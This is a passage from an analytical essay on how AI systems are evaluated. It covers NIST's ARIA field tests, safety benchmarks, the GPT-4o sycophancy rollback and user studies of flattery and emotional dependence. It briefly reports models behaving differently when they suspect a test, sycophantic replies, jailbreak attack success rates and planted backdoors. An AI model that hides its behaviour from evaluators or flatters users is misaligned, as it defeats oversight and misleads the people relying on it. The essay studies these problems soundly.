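Both papers assume that tests influence what developers build. The history of benchmarks supports this, but a company that can sell a system to replace call-centre staff has a reason to build it whatever the tests measure. It is also unclear how much people will add as models improve. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. If a model does a task better without help, a centaur test may mostly measure how much the human partner worsens the result. That would still be useful to a hospital that requires a doctor to approve every decision, but the test would be a poor way to find the limits of what the model can do.

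HALIE had already tested people and language models together in 2022, so centaur evaluations are feasible. The new proposal has not yet produced comparable results. In mid-2026 the project page at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, where Brynjolfsson works, listed its own evaluations as "currently being prepared". *UpBench* (2025), a benchmark of AI agents on labour-market tasks, cites the proposal as a reason to include human feedback in the design of a test. It also cites research in which giving people a chance to correct a system reduced their trust in it, even when the system became more accurate. A centaur test that recorded only the final result would not detect this loss of trust.

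### What conferences accept

Reviewers tend to favour work that beats a previous score, so some reformers have tried to change the rules for publication. In 2021, NeurIPS opened a separate track for datasets and benchmarks, which gave benchmark makers more recognition and also gave their critics a place to publish. The first year's papers included Raji and colleagues' critique of general-purpose benchmarks.

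For 2026, NeurIPS renamed its Datasets and Benchmarks track the Evaluations and Datasets track. The organisers now define evaluation to include user studies, simulators and qualitative research, and describe benchmarks as one form of evaluation among several. In the call for papers, they invite "human- or interaction-centered evaluations" and do not require a submission to introduce a new model or outperform earlier work. Researchers must release their code if they are presenting a reusable tool such as a benchmark, but not necessarily if their contribution is a study.

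These rules remove a formal obstacle to user studies, but they do not provide reviewers who know how to judge experiments with people, or money for participants. The call also groups user studies with red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, so the number of "human-centred" papers in the track could rise without any more studies of ordinary users. The first papers submitted under the new rules received decisions in September 2026. Comparing the number of user studies among the accepted papers with the number in earlier years would show whether the new name made a difference.

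ICML and NeurIPS have also opened tracks for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting a new method. The papers on centaur evaluation and on testing human–AI teams were both ICML position papers. Such tracks make it easier to publish criticism of benchmarks, but much of that criticism is aimed at improving benchmarks. *Benchmarking Is Broken* (Cheng et al., 2025) proposes PeerBench, in which supervisors would run tests under exam conditions and keep replacing the questions. This could stop developers from training on the test, but it would not involve users. A position paper also takes much less work than a trial, so the tracks can fill with calls for user studies without anyone running one.

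### The US government's field tests

NIST, which had scored DARPA's speech contests, made the most ambitious institutional attempt when it launched the Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme in spring 2024. According to the *ARIA Program Overview*, the programme's question was "What actually happens when people use AI?"

ARIA tests a system in three ways. In model testing, evaluators send it prepared prompts; in red teaming, testers try to make it break its rules; and in field testing, people use it much as the public would. NIST's *AI Evaluations* (2024) called static benchmarks "loose proxies" for how people interact with a system. It said field tests might involve several thousand people over multiple sessions, with control groups, and would examine what people did afterwards.

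The pilot was much smaller. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, report that five organisations submitted seven applications. Testers used them to plan a trip, plan a meal, or learn about a television series without having the plot spoiled. The scores that Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, published for three of these applications drew on the opinions of 19 field testers and 51 red teamers, as well as on experts who read the conversations. The scores run from 0 to 10, and a higher score means a greater risk that the application is invalid or unreliable:

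| Application | Model testing | Red-teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

The results are best compared along each row, because the three applications did different tasks. The television guide looked better with prepared prompts than with field testers, while the meal planner looked much worse. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that the meal planner's users may have missed problems that the experts noticed, that the model may perform poorly on automated prompts, or that the prompts may not resemble what people ask. They also warn that the high scores came from small samples. The pilot report prints only eight prompts for the meal planner, all about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July.

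The television guide shows how users and experts can disagree about the same kind of conversation. Field testers were lukewarm about its usefulness but typically disagreed strongly that it had revealed spoilers. But the experts found that it had broken its rules in some of the field tests. Someone who hasn't seen a series may not recognise a spoiler. The experts also counted withholding permitted information as a violation, which could explain why users found the guide unhelpful without seeing any spoilers.

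ARIA's pilot went further than an ordinary benchmark, but it did not measure what happened to people. The questionnaires printed by NIST (2025) covered whether field testers trusted the application and how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip. Nobody checked whether they did, or whether the meal was safe for someone with an allergy. This was reasonable for a pilot meant to try out the test environment.

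The programme has moved slowly since then. In September 2026, NIST published a manual for planning ARIA-style evaluations, but it does not appear to have reported a field test on the scale it described in 2024. NIST (2026) also launched another programme, Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, which compares developers' models on hidden data, much as the common task framework did. The first three tasks involve analysing images for quantum science, genomics and public safety, and there is no mention of users in the announcement.

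NIST's written guidance followed a similar order, covering benchmarks before tests with people. The agency first sought comments, due in March 2026, on a draft titled *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. According to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, that draft acknowledges that benchmarks are less effective for evaluations that involve a person. On 24 November, NIST released a draft on uplift studies, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is open for comment until February.

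### Whether human scores can be compared

A common objection to user studies is that their results depend on who took part. Suppose one laboratory tests model A and another tests model B on the same task, each with its own participants:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Success without AI | 40% | 80% |
| Success with the model | 60% | 92% |
| Gain in percentage points | 20 | 12 |
| Reduction in failures | 33% | 60% |

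Model B has the higher score with users, but its users also did better without AI. Subtracting each group's score without AI puts model A ahead, while counting the share of failures each model prevented puts model B ahead. None of these calculations is wrong, and the data can't show which model would be better for a new group of people.

To solve this, each laboratory can assign its own participants at random to A or B. The two groups will then be similar apart from chance, and researchers can combine the differences from several laboratories, as medical researchers combine trials of a drug. METR did something similar within one study when it gave programmers either Opus 4.6 or Fable 5. The approach is expensive, because every new model needs new participants and a comparison with an older model. People also get better at using AI, so last year's results with the older model may no longer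 be a fair baseline. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is entirely about the methodological problems of uplift studies, which suggests that researchers do not yet have a routine procedure.

A hospital that only wants to know whether its own nurses make fewer mistakes with a translation system needs a good study of those nurses, even if the result is hard to compare with another hospital's.

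### Whether a user test would become another leaderboard

A standard user test with a public ranking could make results comparable, but it would also give companies a reason to tune their models to the test. Companies could also try out many versions privately, as some did on Chatbot Arena. If the score included users' satisfaction, companies could raise it by having their models flatter users.

*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) argues that field tests are harder to contaminate than benchmarks because nobody can predict what thousands of different people will type. Reva Schwartz led ARIA in its early stages, so the paper is partly a case for the programme's own method. The argument is convincing about training on the test questions, but a developer can learn what pleases people without knowing the questions. It would help to measure results instead of opinions, and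 to have an independent agency choose new participants and tasks each time, much as NIST kept its test recordings hidden in the speech contests.

ARIA's designers also tried to avoid a simple ranking. Mark Przybocki, a NIST official, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that a single number is "often insufficient" for systems this complex. ARIA instead uses a "measurement tree", a branching diagram in which each score summarises the more detailed scores below it. Answers to individual questions feed into scores for users' opinions and experts' judgements, then into one score for each kind of test, and then into an overall score.

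Greenberg and colleagues' strict rule for comparing two trees ranks one application above another only if it does at least as well at every point. Under this rule, the published scores would leave all three applications unranked even if they had done the same task, because each does better than the others somewhere. A buyer could see what each application is good at, but not which is best overall.

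Adding users to an evaluation doesn't guarantee that they will influence the overall score, however, and people are still tempted to rank applications by that score. Here it is the worst result from the three kinds of test. The meal planner scores 6.30, the highest risk of the three applications. That number comes entirely from the prepared prompts, so the better results with real people don't affect it.

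### Whether machine learning is reinventing user research

Mwesigwa (2025), in *Against 'softmaxing' culture*, remarks that machine-learning researchers are reinventing user research, the central concern of HCI. Mwesigwa adds that HCI researchers accuse machine-learning researchers of misunderstanding research with people, while machine-learning researchers point to technical gaps in HCI. Mwesigwa makes these remarks in a footnote and gives no evidence, but recent papers lend some support to the claim about reinvention. For instance, Schwartz and colleagues describe field testing as relatively new in AI evaluation, though they acknowledge that similar methods are common elsewhere in technology.

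Researchers who reinvent HCI methods waste effort when they repeat old mistakes, such as testing too few people to detect a difference. But HCI methods can't be applied to machine learning unchanged. Lieberman pointed out that a system that adapts to each person is hard to test in a single session. A chatbot may also change halfway through a study if its maker keeps updating it. Someone who doesn't know how a model works may test a version that nobody uses, or blame the model for a fault in the software around it.

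Some researchers have the skills for both machine learning and user studies. Hanna Wallach and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, who worked on the experiment with apartment prices, are machine-learning researchers who have helped run NeurIPS. Their team published the experiment at CHI, perhaps because CHI's reviewers were better able to judge it. Under the 2026 rules, the paper would be within NeurIPS's scope.

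## How the need for a score affects which AI safety problems are studied

Many AI safety researchers publish at the same conferences as other machine-learning researchers, where reviewers can check a benchmark score faster than they can judge a study of users. Ben Recht has described machine learning as a search that concentrates on goals "where hill climbing is possible" and neglects the rest. Hill climbing means making small changes and keeping those that raise a score. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) quote the remark in *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, an ICML position paper, and worry that the same habit now shapes safety research.

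### The selection hypothesis

If Recht's remark applies to safety, then of two equally serious problems, the one researchers can score without involving people will attract more papers, software tools and staff. Researchers could test this selection hypothesis. It is about how they divide their effort between problems, so it could be true even if benchmarks never displaced any user studies.

Counting the papers on each problem can't settle it, because researchers may simply be working on what they consider most dangerous. Better tests would hold seriousness constant, or at least measure it:

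- Take one danger, such as people trusting a model when it is wrong, and compare the amount of work on the part that needs only a model with the amount on the part that needs people.
- Compare problems that gained a benchmark with similar problems that did not, and check whether research on the first group grew faster afterwards.
- Ask safety researchers how serious various problems are, then check whether the easily scored ones get more papers than their ratings would predict.

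The hypothesis would be doubtful if benchmarks usually appeared after interest in a problem had grown, or if it were easy to find staff for problems that can only be studied with people.

The need for a score and the need for human participants are also separate obstacles to studying a safety problem. Researchers can easily score how many planted errors a human reviewer catches, but they have to recruit the reviewers. Studying whether a much more advanced system would resist being switched off requires no human participants, but for years researchers had no system on which to score this.

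### A call for social scientists

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019), written by two OpenAI researchers, argued that safety research was neglecting people. It assumed that human values are too complicated to write down as rules, so developers will ask people many questions about which actions or outcomes are better and train a model on the answers. If people answered reliably, the only uncertainties left would be about machine learning. But people have biases and gaps in their knowledge, and their answers may depend on how a question is worded. Whether the method works is therefore partly a question about psychology, which only experiments can answer.

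Their main example was debate, a proposed training method in which two AI agents argue for different answers and a person decides who won. Suppose one agent recommends a holiday in Alaska and the other Bali. The first points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who hadn't thought about passports can now make a better choice.

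Researchers hope that the most convincing argument in a debate will usually be the honest one. But if the judge is prejudiced, training will reward agents for exploiting the prejudice. Irving and Askell suspected that debate helps judges above some level of ability and makes things worse below it, though they called this only an intuition. Researchers can't locate that level by testing the agents alone.

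Language models in 2019 were too weak to debate such questions, so Irving and Askell proposed experiments in which people played the agents as well as the judge. They adapted the "Wizard of Oz" technique from HCI, in which a person stands in for a machine. Safety researchers were then often limited to video games, simple robotics and toy grid worlds, where many problems involving people would never appear. Most of these researchers had trained in machine learning, which Irving and Askell did not think prepared them well enough to run experiments on people.

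In their announcement on OpenAI's website, Irving and Askell invited applications from full-time social science researchers. One computational cognitive scientist fitted the job description almost exactly, having run experiments with thousands of participants. In *Social scientists interested in AI safety should consider doing direct technical AI safety research*, the scientist later guessed that between zero and two such positions opened each year. OpenAI, DeepMind and a smaller organisation called Ought had advertised them. One applicant to DeepMind reported that the early stages covered neural networks, coding and algorithms, with no questions about research on human participants.

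This is one person's estimate. A shortage of jobs was one obstacle, but the writer also found the work unappealing because it meant using people to imitate AI experiments instead of finding out how people think. The writer advises social scientists to consider technical research, policy or recruiting others to the field.

Researchers did eventually run debate experiments with human judges. For *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had language models argue about texts that the judges could not see. People chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without one. When weaker language models judged instead, their accuracy rose from 48% to 76%. The gain was 28 points in both cases, which makes models a tempting substitute for human judges. But experiments with model judges can't measure how a prejudiced or tired person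 would judge, which was Irving and Askell's original concern.

### A call for machine-learning researchers

Two years after Irving and Askell's paper, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) tried to recruit machine learning researchers, a much larger profession, with *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. The paper sets out research problems in four areas. Robustness means withstanding unusual events and attacks, monitoring means detecting hazards, and alignment means giving systems good objectives. Systemic safety covers the surroundings in which people use AI, such as computer security and political decision-making.

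Dan Hendrycks described the strategy openly in comments for the *Alignment Newsletter*. Hendrycks said that over a third of machine-learning researchers should work on safety, and proposed to win them over with interesting problems and prestige instead of philosophical arguments. The paper avoided the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) because many academics would have stopped reading. In a later co-written post, Hendrycks added that much of the audience would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risks such as human extinction.

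Hendrycks and colleagues often recommended benchmarks, for instance to find where a system breaks down under extreme conditions. They suggested that work on machines that reason about values could start with high scores in the philosophy olympiad, a competition for school pupils. But they ranked problems by importance, neglect and the prospect of progress, and did not tell researchers to pick problems by how easily they could score them. Their list included human wellbeing, and they warned that clicks and viewing time are easy to measure but can work against it.

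The best evidence in the paper for the selection hypothesis is how it treats problems that initially concerned people. The paper explains that human monitors need to know when to trust a model and when to overrule it, or they may defer to it too much. It then proposes research on improving the model's calibration. When a calibrated weather model gives a 70% chance of rain, for example, it rains 70% of the time. Researchers can compute calibration from stored predictions and outcomes.

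Calibration helps reviewers only if they use the model's stated confidence. Suppose a model gives half its answers with 95% confidence and half with 60%, and is right exactly that often. A reviewer who is right 80% of the time on both kinds of question should accept the 95% answers and answer the other questions independently. Together they would be right 87.5% of the time. A reviewer who accepts everything would be right only 77.5% of the time, which is worse than working without the model. The model's calibration is perfect in both cases, so measuring it can't reveal the excessive trust that motivated the research.

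Hendrycks and colleagues want detectors with few false alarms because people who hear too many start to ignore the alarms. Researchers can easily compute a detector's false-alarm rate, but they have to study operators to find out how many false alarms an operator will tolerate.

These examples hold the danger constant, which avoids one weakness of counting papers. But they all come from a single paper, whose intended readers could improve calibration more easily than they could run experiments on trust.

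### Refusals and jailbreaks

Safety has since become a respectable subject in machine learning. Lotfi and colleagues point out that NeurIPS lists safety among its topics and that leading conferences gave awards to alignment and safety research in 2023, 2024 and 2025.

Much of this work uses lists of harmful requests. A model's refusal rate is the share of these requests that it declines. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's rules, and a jailbreak benchmark measures the attack success rate, the share of attempts that work. On one such benchmark, HarmBench, attacks on GPT-4 Turbo succeeded about 0.6% of the time when testers placed copyright-related requests inside jailbreak prompts collected from the internet.

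These tests are cheap to repeat and work well for studying some dangers. For example, researchers can test whether a model will explain how to make a poison without recruiting people who intend to use one. But readers can easily mistake the scores for measurements of harm.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, show how much safety results depend on what people actually ask. For each kind of request, they multiplied the share that a model failed to refuse by how common that kind was in WildChat, a collection of about a million real exchanges with chatbots. The table below gives the results for Claude 3 Haiku, an older model. Its figures come from the paper's appendix because the main text swaps the refusal rates in the first two rows.

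| Type of request | Refused in the benchmark | Share of real requests | Estimated unrefused requests per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 1,150 |
| Violence or extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 120 |
| Hate or toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |

The refusal rates are all above 80%, but the estimated exposure differs about a thousandfold. The estimate holds only if real requests resemble those in the benchmark, and it leaves out severity. One bad answer to someone considering suicide could do more damage than a thousand sexual stories. Even if the estimate included severity, a developer would not know what users did after reading the answers.

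### Two maps of the research

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed papers on AI safety, most of them peer-reviewed. They found 2,666 papers in two academic databases and another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers. They kept 383 after screening and sorted them into eight types of risk.

The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training examples and corrupted images. The second largest dealt with a lack of monitoring and included research on explaining models' decisions. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, such as agents that tamper with their own reward or resist correction. The most common method was to develop an algorithm and test it on data. Experiments with simulated agents were the second most common.

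At first sight this fits the selection hypothesis well, because researchers can add noise to a dataset and measure the effect within an hour. Work on undesirable behaviour was scarce and much of it was still theoretical, even though such problems can be studied without users. This suggests that the lack of anything to score can hold back research on a problem.

Some of the pattern comes from how Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh chose papers, though. They searched for words beginning with "safe", "robust" and "align", and "robust" is the usual word for methods that cope with noise. They excluded papers about a single narrow application that offered no wider lesson, which could easily rule out a trial of a hospital's diagnostic system. They also left out internet forums, where researchers discuss many of the more speculative dangers. Their search ended in November 2023, so it missed most research on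 current chatbots.

They also mapped which words occurred together in titles and abstracts. The largest cluster concerned people, health, society, trust and accountability. Evidently, safety researchers often give human welfare as a reason for their work, but a map of words can't show how many of them tested anything with people.

Yu and colleagues searched machine-learning, language and ethics conferences, along with preprints, for papers that mentioned both a benchmark and a safety-related term. They classified the benchmarks in batches and stopped at 210, when new ones revealed no new patterns.

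| Feature | Benchmarks, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Uses a fixed, predefined set of test data | 186 |
| Tests only for risks that are already well understood | 170 |
| Relies mainly or only on a pass-or-fail result | 166 |
| Tests single exchanges, not longer conversations | 143 |
| Distinguishes degrees of harm | 36 |

Only two benchmarks looked for entirely unforeseen behaviour. Of the 36 that graded harm, 14 gave a principled reason for their grades.

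Some of these figures are unsurprising, since most benchmarks naturally use fixed data and target risks that someone has already described. But about two-thirds of the benchmarks tested only single exchanges, even though researchers can test longer conversations automatically with a simulated user. This suggests that convenience affects test design even when no human participants are needed. Yu and colleagues regard their exact counts as indicative. The counts don't separate benchmarks with human participants from the rest, and because they come from a search for the word "benchmark", they can't show how much safety research uses other methods.

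The team's own demonstration illustrates how strongly researchers are drawn to producing a score. To put their recommendations into practice, they built a benchmark of how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental-health problems. They used health surveys to estimate how common each problem was and a clinical scale to weight its severity. But no teenagers took part in the conversations, and a language model graded the answers. Its grades matched an expert's exactly on 77% of the 30 answers the expert checked.

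In scenarios about suicide attempts, models from OpenAI and Anthropic each gave inadequate answers in 12.5% of cases. But Yu and colleagues estimated about 14 times as much potential harm from the OpenAI model, largely because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. This estimate is more useful than a failure rate alone for deciding where to look first, though they note that it does not measure how many teenagers came to harm.

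### Scores that rise without safety work

A safety benchmark can also attract work because its score is easy to raise. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) compared dozens of language models on safety benchmarks and on tests of general ability. They combined each model's results on the ability tests into one number and ranked the models by it. On many of the safety benchmarks, the models ranked in nearly the same order.

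A developer could therefore improve such a score by training a more capable model, and then present the gain in capability as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues named their paper, "Safetywashing", after this practice. The practice would distort the choice of problems in a different way than the selection hypothesis describes, because researchers would crowd into areas that were improving without their help.

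A safety benchmark can still be useful when its scores closely match models' general capability. If more capable models do give fewer false answers, their users benefit and safety researchers can work on other problems. But the match has been found only in the models tested so far, and a more capable model could break the pattern, for example by using its knowledge to mislead people more skilfully.

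### Whether "safe" has a right answer

Lotfi and colleagues argue that benchmarks are riskier in safety research than in research on what machines can do. They call a problem "world-side" if its right answer doesn't depend on who is judging, such as whether a photograph contains a bird or who has won a game of Go. Whether a system is aligned, interpretable or safe is a "human-side" problem, because people have to work out together what would count as success, and they disagree.

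A 2017 result they cite, by Alexandra Chouldechova, shows that such disagreement can be mathematical. Suppose a program predicts which defendants will reoffend. In group A, 50 out of 100 will reoffend, and in group B, 20 out of 100 will. In each group, the program flags 80% of those who will reoffend, and 80% of the people it flags do reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders correctly flagged | 40 of 50 | 16 of 20 |
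| Others wrongly flagged | 10 of 50 | 4 of 80 |
| Share of others wrongly flagged | 20% | 5% |

The program is equally reliable for both groups by two reasonable standards, but people in group A who will not reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged as those in group B. As long as the groups reoffend at different rates and the program makes mistakes, it can't meet all three standards at once. Someone has to decide which matters most before a benchmark can rank programs by fairness.

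Lotfi and colleagues conclude from this that researchers are improving proxies such as refusal rates before anyone has checked that the proxies track the goal. Effort then goes to whichever measure becomes popular first. They add that mistakes are becoming harder to correct, because regulators have begun to write benchmark methods into rules for AI.

The distinction is useful, but it does not divide safety from the rest of machine learning as neatly as they suggest. Some safety questions are matters of fact, such as whether a model copied a file it was told to leave alone, or whether its instructions for making a toxin would work. Many tests of ability also depend on human judgement, as the long dispute over how to score translations shows.

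Lotfi and colleagues also say that decades of experience have given researchers confidence in ability benchmarks. That confidence is better justified for comparing models than for predicting what users will achieve. The medical trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues showed that ability benchmarks, too, can fail to measure progress toward the goal.

Testing with people would not remove the disagreement either. A trial could measure how many defendants a judge wrongly detains with the program's help, but it could not determine how to weigh those errors against crimes committed by people the judge releases. Lotfi and colleagues look to philosophy and political science for how to weigh them. Their argument therefore supports using a wider range of methods more directly than it supports user studies.

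They respond to several objections. They agree that alignment needs better measurement, not less, and object only to letting a metric decide which research succeeds before anyone has validated it. A harder objection is that nobody can observe the ideas that were supposedly abandoned because of benchmarks. They concede this and compare the situation to conservation, where people protect many species without knowing which will turn out to be essential. They also cite evidence that the range of topics in AI research has stopped widening, but that evidence covers AI as a whole, and they acknowledge that computing costs, the structure of the industry and the success of existing methods all contribute.

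### Other reasons for the same pattern

Some dangers are best studied without users. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a backdoor, a hidden weakness that an attacker plants during training. A face-recognition system might work normally until someone wearing a particular piece of jewellery tries to enter the building. Researchers can test a detection method by planting a backdoor and checking whether the method finds it. Adding participants would make the experiment slower and no more informative. Researchers can also study much of a model's deception this way, by setting up a situation that favours false reports and comparing the model's reports with its actions. A low share of user studies in safety research is therefore not evidence of neglect unless these dangers are first separated from those that depend on people's reactions.

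Researchers' training is probably the strongest alternative to the selection hypothesis. People who have spent years building models will tend to choose problems that involve building models, even if an experiment on people would produce an equally clear number. Hendrycks and colleagues say they concentrate on empirical machine-learning research because they expect most of their readers to do it. The DeepMind applicant's interviews also suggest that training matters. One could distinguish the two explanations by following psychologists who join safety teams. If they also come to choose problems that need no participants, training can't be the whole reason.

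Funders may also influence which problems are studied, but there is little evidence on this. A foundation that mainly fears human extinction might pay for research on deceptive models and leave research on lonely chatbot users to others, regardless of which benchmarks exist. Lotfi and colleagues emphasise commercial funding, which they think favours research with quick returns. Comparing rejected grant applications with accepted ones would help show whether funders object to the topics of user studies or to their cost.

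Companies also need to decide whether to release a model. They want test results within days or weeks, before the public has used it, and no experiment that short can show how a year of daily conversation affects someone. This pressure would favour automatic tests even if every researcher and funder wanted slower studies. The pressure is also partly a cause of the need for a score, so this explanation complements the selection hypothesis more than it competes with it. The remedy would differ, though. If deadlines are the main problem, companies could keep their automatic tests and pay for longer studies after release.

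The selection hypothesis is plausible but unproven. The evidence for it is strongest in cases like calibration, where researchers started with a problem involving people and ended with a measure that doesn't require them. The case that it explains the overall balance of safety research is much weaker, because researchers' training and honest disagreements about what is dangerous could also produce that balance.

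### Models that suspect a test

Testing a model without human users can give an invalid result, even for dangers that involve no user. Hendrycks and colleagues warned in 2021 that models might learn to behave differently when observed. They cited an experiment in which simulated organisms evolved to "play dead" while being monitored, and Volkswagen cars designed to get past emissions monitors.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, reported in December 2026 that current models often suspect they are being tested.

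A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as usual, but even a modest change in behaviour could make its score misleading. Suppose a model breaks its rules in 1% of cases when it suspects a test and in 10% when it does not. If it suspects a test in 90% of evaluation cases, evaluators will record a failure rate of 1.9%. If it suspects one in only 20% of ordinary use, the real rate will be 8.2%. Adding more test items of the same kind would make the 1.9% estimate more precise but no closer to the real rate.

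Studies of users have a related weakness, since participants may also behave better when they know someone is watching. But people doing their own work give a model fewer signs that it is being tested than a set of invented emergencies does. Developers still need artificial tests for the most dangerous behaviour, because finding it in a study of users would mean letting it happen to someone. Those tests have to be realistic enough that the model can't distinguish them from real use.

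## Safety risks that depend on how people respond to AI

Researchers can find a backdoor in a model without studying users, but flattery does harm only if someone believes it or acts on it. Emotional dependence, persuasion, misuse and over-reliance also depend on how people respond. Researchers have now studied all five risks in experiments with people, though they began much earlier with some than with others.

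### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Three days later, the company began to withdraw the update because the model had become noticeably sycophantic, meaning it agreed with users or flattered them too readily. Its responses also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company had checked beforehand:

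- Static tests of mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness generally looked good.
- The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. None of the tests used to approve releases tracked sycophancy.
- In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new model.
- Some of the expert testers who spent time talking to the model said it felt slightly off, though none explicitly flagged sycophancy.

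The update's numbers were good, but testers were uneasy about it. OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

The company's explanation of the cause makes the A/B result less surprising. It had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The A/B test, which helped to justify the release, also measured users' approval, so it was unlikely to reveal a fault caused by training the model to win that approval.

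OpenAI did test with users, so this isn't simply a case of benchmarks displacing them. But the company measured users' approval, not what the conversations led them to do. The expert testers came closest to finding the problem, but they had no score to weigh against the other test results. OpenAI has since promised to block releases on the basis of such judgements even when A/B tests look good. This account is the company's own, and it leaves out the test scores and the number of testers who objected.

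### What flattery does to people

Static tests of sycophancy measure different behaviors. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses tests of how often a model abandons a correct answer under pressure, how often it echoes a user's opinions, and, in ELEPHANT, how far it protects a user's self-image. A model can do well on one test and badly on another. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports that Gemini was the most sycophantic model on SycEval, which mainly covers factual claims, and the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT.

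After the failed update, OpenAI began to score sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training GPT-5. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the score on a fixed set of messages fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. The A/B figures are better evidence because they come from real conversations, but they still don't measure how users responded to the replies.

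Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied both sycophancy in models and its effects on people. They first scored 11 models on requests for advice and other fixed texts. The models endorsed people's actions 49% more often than humans did. On 2,000 posts from an online forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time on average.

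They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic model or a more candid one. After eight turns, those who had used the sycophantic model rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where participants imagined themselves in someone else's dilemma, so role-play may exaggerate the effects.

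Cheng and colleagues measured participants' intentions after a single conversation and did not check who later apologised. They also compared two kinds of model but had no control group without AI advice.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people a selection of 30 decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either chatted with a model or decided without one. The ordinary model gave 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it. Even so, people who started out leaning in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no chat. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that the model would push them further apart.

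Conlon and Schwardmann think people learned something from the model and took its bias into account. A deliberately more sycophantic version brought people together less, but did not leave them further apart than having no chat did.

These results are compatible. For example, without advice, stingy people might give a stranger £2 and generous people £8. After talking to a mildly flattering model, they might give £3 and £7, and after talking to a candid one, £4 and £6. The flattering model would then be better than no advice but worse than candid advice. The subject probably matters too, since people can learn less from a model that has been given one side of a quarrel than from one that can explain how an investment works.

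Researchers at Anthropic were measuring sycophancy in language models in 2022, but large experiments on its effects did not appear until 2025. By the time of the failed GPT‑4o update, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

### Emotional dependence

People grew attached to chatbots long before anyone studied this in a large trial. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the simple chatbot ELIZA at MIT in the 1960s, was disturbed by how readily people confided in it.

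In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025). The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice.

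The assigned conditions made little difference. People given personal topics ended up 0.03 points lonelier, on a scale from 1 to 4, than those who could choose their own, but slightly less dependent on the chatbot. However, people who spent longer with ChatGPT each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end, even after the researchers adjusted for initial levels of each.

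But participants chose how long to talk, so something else in their lives could explain both the heavy use and the loneliness. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so the slight overall fall in loneliness might have been due to the season. The average participant talked for only 5.3 minutes a day, so the trial provided little evidence about people who spend whole evenings with a chatbot.

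In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) changed the model's behaviour instead. They adjusted its internal activity by set amounts to make it warmer or colder, much as a drug trial varies the dose. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one of five versions every weekday for four weeks.

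After the first conversation, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. But over the weeks, people became sadder about ending their conversations, and this sadness grew faster with the warm versions. After a month, the warm versions had produced no detectable benefit to emotional or social health. About 23% of all participants came to like the model less while wanting it more. Kirk and colleagues estimated that giving 23 people a warm version instead of a cold one would add one person to this group.

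A company that collected ratings after one conversation would have overestimated how much people like a warm model in the long run. Companies often train chatbots on such ratings, so this finding is more useful than another warmth score would have been. People also became most attached to a moderately warm model, because the warmest one put them off.

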